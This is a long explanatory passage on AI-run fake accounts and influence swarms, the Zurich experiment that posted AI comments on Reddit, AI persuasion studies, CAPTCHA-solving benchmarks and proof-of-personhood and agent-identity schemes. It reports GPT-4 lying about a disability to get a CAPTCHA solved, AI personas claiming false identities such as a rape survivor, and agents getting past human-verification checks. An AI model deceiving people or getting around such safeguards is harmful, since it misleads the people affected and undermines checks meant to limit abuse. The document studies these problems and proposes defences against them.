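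Groups linked to Iran, China and Israel have used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate activity with limited human input, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. It is less clear how independent these systems are. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes sets of personas that people still direct from swarms that adapt and pursue a goal with some autonomy. It notes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

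### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known test of AI personas on real people took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its members. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the others at random to one of three treatments. It wrote 16 replies to each post and had a model choose the best in a knockout tournament. It then waited, usually around 15 minutes, before posting the winner. A researcher reviewed every comment.

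| Source of the reply | Information used | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | The post | 16.8% |
| Personalised AI | The post, and guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| Community-aligned AI | The post, with a model trained on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Ordinary users | Whatever they chose | 2.7% |

The difference between the AI and ordinary users is much too large to be chance. But the users were not a control group. They chose which posts to answer, and few of them can have written 16 drafts of a reply. The researchers also excluded deleted posts, leaving 478 of the 1,061 they had answered. The Decoder gives broader totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is almost three times the human rate, but less than half the rate for personalised replies in the draft paper.

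Personalised replies had a success rate only 1.2 percentage points higher than generic ones, well within the margin of error. No one checked whether the posters still held their new views a week later. Also, people who visit this forum have asked to hear the other side.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. The comments were in 1,515 different threads, so the accounts could rarely support one another. The experiment therefore tested whether one fake person, rather than a fake crowd, can persuade. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, and in 64.7% it appealed to personal experience. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials, which are easier for a reader to check than personal experience.

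The researchers wrote that no user had ever voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the comments. However, Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a news report that Administrata republished.

### Objections to the experiment

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned that the forum's members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

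The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Their argument about method had some merit, since participants in most persuasion studies are paid and know they are being observed. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without deceiving anyone. However, such a test cannot show whether a real person would change their mind.

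The researchers' defence is weakest on harm. They relied on their own review to keep harmful comments off the forum, but they let through a false claim to have survived rape. They also profiled users without their consent, which worried a data protection official interviewed by Swissinfo.

The university at first called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. After Reddit's top lawyer said that the company was considering legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

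### The forecast of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is about fake crowds. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

Their main concern is "synthetic consensus". People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, which makes sense only if those others formed their views independently. If one operator writes 40 of the 60 comments under an article about a new bus lane, a reader may mistake one opinion for 40 independent ones. A peer-to-peer network has the same problem if it counts one machine as 40 and stores 40 copies of a file on it.

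Some of the article's evidence comes from measurements. Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. The article also cites research on Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Other evidence requires more interpretation. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, and the article infers that the network is meant for the software that collects training data for language models.

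The most alarming harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe are forecasts. They imagine an operator running thousands of personas, testing millions of small variations in wording, and driving critics out of public life. At the extreme, swarms could spread so much doubt about electoral commissions and courts that the public would accept a postponed election. Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms are designed and paid for. They also expect some people to protect themselves by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets.

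They attribute the limits of the 2016 campaign partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, constraints that AI could remove. There might then be far more propaganda next time, but not necessarily more people seeing it, because a thousand new accounts with no followers have no audience, however well written their posts are.

### Evidence about opinions and votes

AI can clearly persuade people who talk with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments in which people held written conversations with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which, and the models were more persuasive. Sceptics doubt that such conversations will happen often enough outside experiments to matter.

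*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the strongest field evidence for the sceptics. The researchers recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

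The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, this would mean a shift of 1 percentage point from hidden persuasion, which could easily be chance, and 21 points from the open conversation. Hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work, but that explains only part of the difference. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the participants in that group never encountered the subject. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average shift would still be only about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

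This experiment did not test a swarm either, since each participant dealt with one assistant and nobody saw a false majority. An operator with fake accounts can join discussions where the subject has already come up, which a personal chatbot cannot do. But people probably pay less attention to a stranger's comment than to an assistant they have used for a month.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer to testing a fake crowd. In laboratory groups that had to agree on a description, people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they believed to be AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. This gives some support to the idea that the number of agents matters, although agreeing on a description is very different from changing a vote.

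In October 2026, officials and researchers were worried about AI-planned foreign campaigns against the US midterm elections in November, but Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that it was unclear whether any were then targeting the vote. Russian operators did use bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated videos, including clips of Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The high view counts show that the bots worked, but they don't measure how many people watched.

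A Chinese-linked network known as Spamouflage also posed as American voters on X. Tang (2026) reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". Linvill said the network was famously bad at imitating Americans. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but still considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

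So far, the sceptics have the stronger case on whether these campaigns affect votes. But their evidence covers only campaigns that have been detected, which are likely to be the clumsier ones.

Fake accounts can also do harm without changing anyone's opinion. Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that Russian campaigns now mostly try to change what people talk about. Spamouflage has been more effective at silencing people than at impersonation. Linvill told Tang that its accounts very frequently harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

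This kind of harassment depends on having many accounts, so it would be harder if each account took more money or effort to keep. Schroeder and colleagues suggest small subscription fees and repeated checks that a verified account is still in the same hands. They warn against requiring real names, which might deter bots but would endanger dissidents who need anonymity to speak safely. Some of the people Spamouflage attacks would be among those endangered.

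## Proving that a person is behind an account

A website can limit fake accounts without asking for real names if it can establish that each new customer is a person and has not signed up before. The second is much harder to establish. Even if the rail company set every customer a puzzle that no software could solve, the tout could solve 200 of them himself in an afternoon.

Websites already use puzzles, phone numbers, and identity documents combined with a face check to verify that a customer is a person. Each method is harder to cheat than the one before, but also more demanding for honest customers. Personhood credentials are meant to be as hard to cheat as a document check, without the loss of privacy.

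### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that most people can solve and most software, in theory, cannot. Early ones showed distorted letters for the visitor to type. In newer ones, the visitor may have to slide a jigsaw piece into a gap or click icons in a certain order. The puzzle takes an honest visitor a few seconds and reveals nothing about who they are.

Bot operators got around CAPTCHAs long before software could solve them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes services that pass the puzzles to human workers for a fraction of a cent each. It also cites a test in which GPT-4, which could not yet see images, persuaded a sceptical worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to have a disability.

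Current models can solve many of the puzzles themselves. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. These are the average success rates of the three models that did best on the plain puzzles.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain puzzles | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Puzzles on a cluttered page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions of five types | 62% | 24% | 37% |
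| Eight types, with a check on how the agent solved them | 24% | 45% | 26% |

Distorted text is no longer a reliable obstacle, since four of the eight models transcribed it correctly every time. In the last test, the site also recorded the agent's clicks and drags, and rejected a correct answer if these actions did not fit a proper way of solving the puzzle. Claude Opus had scored 88% on the same eight puzzle types without this check, so it could usually find the answer, but not by a method the site accepted.

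A website can therefore still stop many agents by looking at how they solve a puzzle, but this may not last. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a similar test from a year earlier, the best agents scored 53.3 percentage points lower than people. The two tests used different puzzles, so their scores are not directly comparable, and stronger models have come out since both. Websites also have to limit retries, because an agent with a 45% chance of solving each puzzle has an 83% chance of solving at least one out of three.

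Harder puzzles would stop more agents but also more people. Adler and colleagues point out that many website operators used CAPTCHAs only to make abuse unprofitable and never expected them to keep out every bot. But CAPTCHAs add only a fraction of a cent to the cost of each account, which is too little to make abuse unprofitable even for a seller of fake comments who earns $2 from each.

### Phone numbers

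A website that texts a code to a new customer confirms only that the customer can receive messages at that number. As the Cambridge price index showed, this check makes fake accounts more expensive, but it does not prove that two customers are different people.

Phone verification takes honest customers only a few seconds, but it also reduces their privacy in a way that a CAPTCHA doesn't. Most people give the same number to their bank, their dentist and every shop that asks, so companies can use it to link their records of the same person.

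Phone checks are still useful where each fake account is worth little. X requires a unique phone number from contributors to Community Notes, its fact-checking programme, to make it harder for one person to rate notes from many accounts.

### Identity documents and face checks

When Ruth opens a bank account online, the bank may ask her to photograph her passport and take a selfie or short video. Software, sometimes with help from staff, checks whether the passport looks genuine and whether the two faces match. A *liveness check* also tries to confirm that the camera is filming a person who is present, rather than a photograph or recording.

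This is much stronger than a phone check because the bank learns Ruth's legal identity. It can notice that she already has an account, and the police can find her if she commits fraud. But she has to give the bank her name, date of birth and face, which is reasonable for a bank but excessive for a gardening forum.

A fraudster can attack either half of the check. Some passports and identity cards contain a chip with digitally signed information, which a forger cannot alter without invalidating the signature. Cards in the United States often lack such a chip, so a website has to rely on a photograph of the card, which is easier to fake.

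Face checks have become less reliable as AI-generated video has improved. American guidance on identity checks suggested asking applicants to move their heads in a certain way to show that the video was live. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could increasingly imitate such movements. Romance scammers already swap faces on live calls, but this does not show how often a bank's software fails, because a hopeful victim is probably easier to deceive.

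The false match rate, the usual published measure of face recognition accuracy, is how often a system mistakes one person for another. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has noted, it does not account for attempts to spoof the system, so a very low rate is no evidence of protection against deepfakes.

A fraudster can often pay a real person instead of using a deepfake. People sell photographs of themselves holding their passports, and one customer on RentAHuman wanted workers to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. A worker can pass every part of such a check with their own face and passport, then hand over the account.

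### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed personhood credentials. Unlike a passport, such a credential would show that its holder is a person without revealing who they are. The proposal builds on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s. An *issuer*, such as a government or a charity, must give each person at most one credential. The system must also prevent anyone from using the credential to trace what its holder does online, even if the issuer and the websites share all their records.

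Suppose Ruth goes to a government office to enrol. An official looks at her passport and checks that nobody has already used its number to get a credential. Her phone then generates two linked numbers, a *private key* and a *public key*. The public key is easy to calculate from the private key, but the reverse is practically impossible. The private key stays on her phone, and the office adds the public key to a list of valid keys. The office records that someone has used her passport number, but not which key on the list is hers. It must also avoid recording the time of each step, or it could later use the times to match her passport number to her key.

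An issuer could instead check each person's iris or fingerprints, or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they have not enrolled before, because a person's friends from work and friends from a choir could each vouch for them without knowing that the other group had done so.

Later, the rail company asks Ruth to prove that she holds a valid credential. If she gave her public key to every website she visited, they could use it to link her visits. She instead uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

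A game shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Ruth has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he brings them out again, Ruth tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

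Ruth's phone proves a different statement, "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on this list." Modern systems replace the rounds of questions with a calculation that the phone does by itself. The rail company can check the result but cannot tell which of perhaps millions of keys is hers.

So far, this would not stop her from proving the same thing 200 times and opening 200 accounts. The rail company also needs to know whether this credential has been used there before. Ruth's phone therefore calculates a pseudonym, which cryptographers call a *nullifier*, from her secret and the name of the service:

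*pseudonym* = *H*(*secret*, *service*)

*H* is a one-way function, which always gives the same result for the same inputs but cannot practically be reversed. The zero-knowledge proof also covers this calculation, so Ruth cannot make up a pseudonym. This example uses invented and much shortened values, and Daniel is another customer.

| Who is signing up | Pseudonym at the rail company | Pseudonym at a forum |
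|---|---|---|
| Ruth, first account | 7F3A | C21E |
| Ruth, second attempt | 7F3A | C21E |
| Daniel, first account | 90B4 | 15D8 |

When Ruth tries to open a second account, the rail company finds 7F3A in its records and refuses. If the rail company and the forum compare their records, they can't tell that 7F3A and C21E belong to the same person. The secret has to be long and random, because if it were her passport number, the forum could put every possible passport number through the function until one produced C21E.

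A service can also allow each person more than one account. For example, it could let Ruth add a 1, 2 or 3 to the inputs, which would give her at most three pseudonyms that nobody could link to one another. This would suit a forum where people want to keep their professional and private lives apart.

The credential does not stop the rail company and the forum from linking Ruth's accounts through other information, such as an email address she gives to both or a browser that both recognise.

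### Renting credentials

Although the tout cannot invent 200 people, he can pay 200 real people to prove their personhood to the rail company and hand him the accounts. If each person charges *r*, *N* accounts cost him about *N* × *r*, on top of his other costs. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this on a large scale wherever a service does not limit how many accounts each credential can open.

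With the earlier figures of $40 profit per seat, $1,000 for software and 50 cents per account in running costs, the tout would earn $6,900 from 200 seats before paying for any credentials. Nobody knows what people would charge for them, but offers on RentAHuman for similar jobs give a rough idea.

| Price per credential | Similar offer on RentAHuman | Cost of 200 credentials | The tout's result |
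|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Median for referral and promotion fraud | $800 | $6,100 profit |
| $13 | Median for credential and account fraud | $2,600 | $4,300 profit |
| $150 | One verified account on a financial platform | $30,000 | $23,100 loss |

The tout breaks even at $34.50 per credential. The comment seller, who earns $2 from each account, would lose money even at $4. Personhood credentials would therefore end a lot of the abuse that earns little per account, but more lucrative abuse would continue at a higher cost to the abuser.

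This comparison may understate the tout's difficulties, because he also has to find people willing to rent out their credentials. A seller of phone numbers can order another thousand SIM cards, but each person can supply only one account with the rail company. The tout would start with those who charge least and pay more as they ran out. Anyone who rented out their credential would also give up their own cheap seat, and could lose access to the rail company if it caught them.

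Adler and colleagues suggest several ways to make renting less attractive. The first is *expiry*, which requires people to renew their credential or prove regularly that they still control it. Suppose a government wants to run 1,000 fake accounts for a year and can rent credentials for $13 each. If each account needed only one proof, the government would pay $13,000. If the platform asked for a new proof every month, and the owners charged $13 each time, the government would pay $156,000. Even that might not deter it, and honest users would also have to provide a new proof every month.

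A service can also ban a pseudonym permanently. If the rail company catches the tout using 7F3A and bans it, he has to find another person before he can replace it. If the company relied on phone checks instead, he could replace an American account for about 26 cents.

The issuer can also *revoke* a lost or stolen credential, but replacing it can undermine bans. If Ruth reports her phone lost and gets a new credential with a new secret, her pseudonym at every service changes. Someone the rail company had banned could do the same and return without being recognised. Renewing a credential causes the same problem if the issuer replaces the secret each time.

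Revocation also conflicts with privacy. An issuer that never recorded which key was Ruth's cannot tell which one to cancel. It could give her a backup code when she enrolled, or make credentials expire quickly to limit how long a stolen one is useful. Adler and colleagues accept that some issuers may choose an imperfect recovery process to protect privacy.

The limit also depends on how many issuers a service accepts. If the rail company accepts four and each gives Ruth one credential, she can open four accounts. The tout then needs 50 willing people instead of 200. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over its users. They want each person to be able to get more than one credential but not many.

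### What a verified person can still do

A personhood credential shows that a person took part when the account was opened. Ruth could verify her account and then leave everything else to her agent. This may be harmless, but a dating site might reasonably forbid it, and would struggle to enforce the rule. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs of an agent, such as activity at all hours. This check would have caught the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, but it might have missed the one in the WhatsApp experiment, which went offline at night.

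The person behind an account can also be a criminal. A scam syndicate could enrol its own workers, by force if necessary, although each ban would shut one worker out of that platform. The Zurich researchers would have needed 34 willing people for their 34 Reddit accounts, and could not have replaced the accounts that Reddit blocked just by registering again.

A personhood credential would have let GitHub suspend the agent's operator and stop them from coming back under another name. But Shambaugh wanted to reach the operator, which the credential is designed to prevent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing over harm by an agent requires identifying the person responsible, and that their credential alone does not make this possible. They suggest linking agents to their users' credentials, but expect that agents will need identifiers of their own.

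A credential does even less about an agent's mistakes, or about break-ins that need no account.

### World ID

World ID is the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, developed the project, which was formerly called Worldcoin. It uses the Orb, a metal sphere that scans a person's face and iris. According to TokenPost, the Orb turns the scan into a code and deletes the images, and a network of computers keeps anonymised fragments to check that nobody registers twice.

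Some observers are uneasy about Altman's two companies because OpenAI sells the agents that make Tools for Humanity's World ID more useful. *Personhood credentials* also had two OpenAI employees among its lead authors. It thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for his contributions but states that it does not endorse World ID.

About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That was about three times the July 2024 total. Only about 1.1 million were in North America. These figures don't measure whether fraud has fallen on any platform that uses the system.

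World has concentrated on finding such platforms. ForkLog reported that Tinder extended a trial from Japan to the United States, where verified users get a badge on their profile. Zoom planned to use World ID against deepfakes in video calls, and DocuSign was testing it for digital signatures. World also announced a tool that lets musicians reserve concert tickets for verified people, much as the rail company tried to stop the tout. In October 2026 it added a service for banks that combines liveness checks with cryptographic credentials (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

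The strength of the proof behind a World ID varies. A company can accept an Orb scan, a government document or just a selfie, and only the Orb scan provides what World calls "Proof of Human". EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that this proof still required a visit to an Orb in October, even though people could download the app in far more places. A selfie has the same weaknesses as any other face check. Users can therefore learn little from a "World ID" badge unless the platform explains which proof it required.

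World redesigned the system in April 2026. It announced that the new version lets people recover a lost account and uses nullifiers that work only once. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that each verification now produces a token for one service, so services cannot use it to track a person across them. This improves privacy, but a platform that wants to limit accounts still needs something that stays the same when a person returns, because a token that changed every time could not reveal that a customer had come back for a second account.

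Governments have been less welcoming than companies. Bhattacharya's *World ID biometric project partners with Tinder, Zoom, and Docusign* reports that regulators in countries including Kenya and Brazil have rejected the project. Adler and colleagues note that some earlier restrictions on Worldcoin were later lifted.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

Governments can issue similar credentials themselves, as the Canadian province of British Columbia already does. The European Union has a much larger project, a phone app that stores digital versions of identity cards, driving licences and other documents. EU law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026.

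Most EU countries will be late in providing a digital identity wallet. Only three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). A year earlier, developers had complained that the specifications kept changing, according to Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI wallet be ready in 2026*. GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* says that businesses in regulated sectors must accept the wallet about a year after the original deadline. Ozols stressed that using it will be optional for the public.

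The wallet should let people reveal only part of a document. Someone buying wine could prove that she is an adult without giving her name or date of birth. This would be better than photographing a passport, but the wallet would not necessarily be a personhood credential, because shops might still be able to link her purchases.

A digital signature proves that the document is genuine, but HPI, a German computing institute, explains that an ordinary signature is also a unique identifier. If the customer shows the same signed document to a wine shop and a pharmacy, the two shops can match her visits even if neither learns her name. The issuer could give her a batch of copies with different signatures, one for each visit. This is expensive, though, and does not prevent tracking if a shop and the issuer compare records, because the issuer knows who received each copy. HPI presents zero-knowledge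 proofs as the alternative. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, also argues for anonymous credentials as a protection against tracking.

That solution has a practical obstacle that brings back the problem of renting. Partisia's *A cryptographer's feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework* explains that phones have a secure chip that can make ordinary signatures without releasing the key, so someone who copied the rest of the credential to another phone could not use it. But current chips cannot do the calculations for some of the most promising anonymous credentials. The phone's ordinary software would have to do them, and the owner could then extract the credential and share it with friends.

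For now, a wallet that is harder to track may also be easier to lend. Better chips could make wallets hard to both track and lend, but they would not stop people from opening accounts on their own phones and selling the passwords.

### Objections and replies

The EU's difficulties illustrate the most common objection, that a system for proving personhood could become a system for tracking people. Supporters reply that cryptography can prevent this. That is true of the design that Adler and colleagues describe, but the public has to rely on what governments and companies actually build. Digital rights groups have warned that the EU's safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). One risk is that websites will ask for more information than they need. The Austrian group epicenter.works objected to draft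 rules that it said would allow this, as heise online reported in *EU Commission undermines data protection of digital wallet*.

People who live under hostile governments may also stay silent because they fear being traced, even if the cryptography works. Few of them can check that it does. Adler and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and suggest independent audits and published software as partial answers.

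Any such system will also leave some people out. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. If a website accepted only credentials based on passports, many of them could not join. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use other evidence, such as biometrics, and that credentials might help people without documents use services that now exclude them. But those people would need an issuer nearby. In April, World was planning to put an Orb within about 5 to 10 minutes of most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, which would not help refugees without papers in rural camps.

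Supporters also say that credentials can be optional. Adler and colleagues recommend using them for additional features and keeping the basic service open to everyone. But they argue that if trustworthy people can easily verify their agents, others will start to suspect unverified agents. The same reasoning applies to people. If most members of a forum have a badge, readers may dismiss anyone without one as a bot, which would make an optional check compulsory in practice. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose not to verify themselves could find their contributions discounted.

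The issuer's power is harder to limit. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, or secretly create thousands of extra ones for its own propaganda accounts. Because the system hides who holds each credential, other users could not easily recognise the false ones. With several issuers, a dissident refused by one could apply to another, and a platform could stop accepting an issuer it no longer trusts. This does less to prevent secret credentials. To detect those, outside auditors would have to compare the number of valid keys with the number of people who enrolled.

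Finally, identity checks create collections of documents that criminals want to steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had sent them for age-related appeals. Such photographs could help a thief pass document checks elsewhere.

Personhood credentials should reduce this risk, because Ruth would show her passport to one issuer instead of sending a copy to every website. The issuer would need to record only that someone had used the passport number. If it kept more, such as iris scans, a single breach could affect everyone who had enrolled, and people cannot replace their irises as they can a passport. Websites could also trick people into uploading their documents by claiming that a credential needed renewing. People who had learned that a website never needs to see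 a passport would be harder to fool.

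## Identifying agents and proving what they are allowed to do

A personhood credential does not show whether a person or her agent is using an account, or what she has allowed the agent to buy. Researchers and standards bodies have therefore proposed giving agents their own identifiers and signed permissions, such as Ruth's £60 limit, that a service can check.

### What an identifier can name

It is not obvious what an identifier for software should refer to. If Ruth's agent overspends, the rail company might want to identify the language model, her setup of it, the program running at the time, or the authority she had given it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats these as four separate types of identity.

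| Type | What it names | Ruth's case | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained parameters and design | The model her vendor hosts, which many other customers also use | Until the developer retrains it |
| Agent | A model with its instructions, tools and credentials | Her booking assistant, with access to her email and browser | One session or task |
| Workload | One running copy of a program | The process that started on her laptop at 9.04 this morning | Usually a short time |
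| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has authorised | Permission to buy one ticket to York | As long as the permission |

The right type of identifier depends on its purpose. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model wants to know everywhere that model is running. If a single agent malfunctions on a website, the website's operator wants to block that agent without blocking everyone else who uses the same model.

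People are easier to identify than agents because each person has one body, which lasts for decades and nobody can duplicate. An agent consists of files and keys. Anyone who has them can start a hundred copies, and each copy can present the same credential. An agent may also start up, make one request and shut down within a second, with no memory of what it did last time, so a service has little to attach a record to. Its behaviour doesn't reliably identify it either, since the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. The classifiers that distinguished browsing agents by their typing and scrolling identified the product, not the individual copy.

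Companies already have a partial solution for their own systems. Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, software on each machine checks which program is requesting a credential and which account it runs under, then issues one that soon expires. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production. SPIFFE can distinguish two copies of the same agent, but it identifies only the program, not the instructions the model has received or what the model will do next.

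*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying an agent by a combination of a digital fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, its cryptographic keys and a link to a responsible person. The proposal addresses the risk that an operator earns a good reputation with one model and then secretly replaces it with a malicious one. It might catch the replacement, although behaviour that varies from run to run makes the comparison harder. A fingerprint of the model would not reveal prompt injection, which changes the text the model reads but not the model itself.

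### How an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth is the most concrete proposal for the open web. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Suppose a company called Errand supplies Ruth's agent and adopts the system the draft describes.

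1. Errand generates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website.
2. When Ruth's agent requests a page from the rail company, Errand's software adds three lines to the request. One gives the web address where Errand publishes its keys. Another lists what the signature covers, which key made it, and when it was made and will expire. The remaining line is the signature, which the software calculates from these details with the private key.
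3. The rail company's server fetches the public key from Errand's site, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed any of the covered details or signed with another key.
4. If the check succeeds, the server knows that the holder of Errand's key signed those details. It can then apply whatever rule the rail company has chosen for Errand, such as allowing 100 requests a minute.

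This improves on current practice, because any program can copy another's browser label, and an agent in a rented data centre may have a network address that someone else had last week. Errand can also replace its keys without losing its reputation, because services recognise it by the web address where it publishes them.

The signature has to cover only the name of the site receiving the request and the address of Errand's keys, not the page or the contents of an order. Someone who obtained a copy of the request could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the contents. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring it would burden every agent.

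There is also no way to revoke a key immediately. If a thief steals Errand's private key, Errand can remove the public key from its website, but other services may keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh their saved copies.

The identifier in this example belongs to Errand, not Ruth. Meunier and Major advise against using keys that represent individual people, since websites could use them for tracking. But if the ticket tout is also an Errand customer, the rail company would see the same identifier on requests from the tout's agent and Ruth's. If it blocked Errand because of the tout, Ruth would lose access too.

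Meunier and Major write that a valid signature in their system does not establish "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". The agent needs something from Ruth to show what she has authorised.

### Adding the user's permission

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a system that builds on two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give an app limited access to an account, such as permission to read a calendar. OpenID Connect adds a way to sign in to one site through an account with another company, the identity provider. Their design uses three tokens:

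- **The user's ID token** identifies Ruth. Her identity provider issues it after she logs in, as it does for ordinary sign-ins.
- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and weaknesses.
- **The delegation token** connects the other two. Ruth signs it, and it sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether she has cancelled it.

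The rail company verifies all three, then compares the agent's request with the limits in the delegation token. It now records that an agent bought the ticket for Ruth, so this is delegation and not impersonation.

Listing an agent's weaknesses in its token could prevent some mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The agent can read only text, so it skips a specialist's video assessment and bases its diagnosis on the rest of the file. The doctor overlooks its standard warning that it has not used all the available information. If the token had recorded that the agent could not process video, the portal could have requested that a person review the recording.

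Ruth would probably prefer to state her limits in plain English, but ordinary software cannot enforce a limit such as "nothing too expensive", and a language model might interpret it differently each time. South and colleagues suggest having a model translate her instructions into exact rules about accounts, files and websites, which she reviews before signing. Conventional software then enforces them. This is a sensible approach, but it depends on Ruth reading the rules. People asked for approval many times tend to give it without looking, and an attacker may be able to influence the translation.

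### A $200 permission

Suppose Ruth wants boots and a tent from Northfell, a fictional American outdoor shop. She signs a permission that lets her agent spend up to $200 there by Sunday. The agent starts a second agent, or *sub-agent*, to find the boots, and signs a narrower permission for it.

| Term | Ruth's permission to her agent | The agent's permission to the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Northfell | Northfell |
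| Goods | Anything | Boots |
| Spending limit | $200 | $120 |
| Expiry | Sunday, midnight | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Can the holder pass it on? | Yes, with narrower terms | No |

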